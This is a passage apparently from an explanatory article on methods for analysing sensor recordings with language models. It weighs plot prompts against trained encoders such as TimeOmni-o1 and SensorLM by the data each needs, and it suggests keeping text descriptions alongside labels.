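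A plot prompt takes the least preparation and makes sense for exploring a recording before choosing a more elaborate method. It can suggest which stretch to measure or which labels a classifier would need. When the same question keeps coming up, the answers from those early prompts can help build a test set if a person checks them first.

**A trained encoder** needs the most data. The two-view model learned from about 240,000 examples and TimeOmni-o1 from more than 500,000, even though both started from existing language models and encoders. Few people with a new sensor have nearly that many. SensorLM's lead over general models on smartwatch data suggests that an encoder can be worth the effort for a company with millions of hours of recordings from one kind of device. A team that may want an encoder later can start with a classifier and save written descriptions alongside the labels, since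 an encoder needs both text and recordings to learn from.
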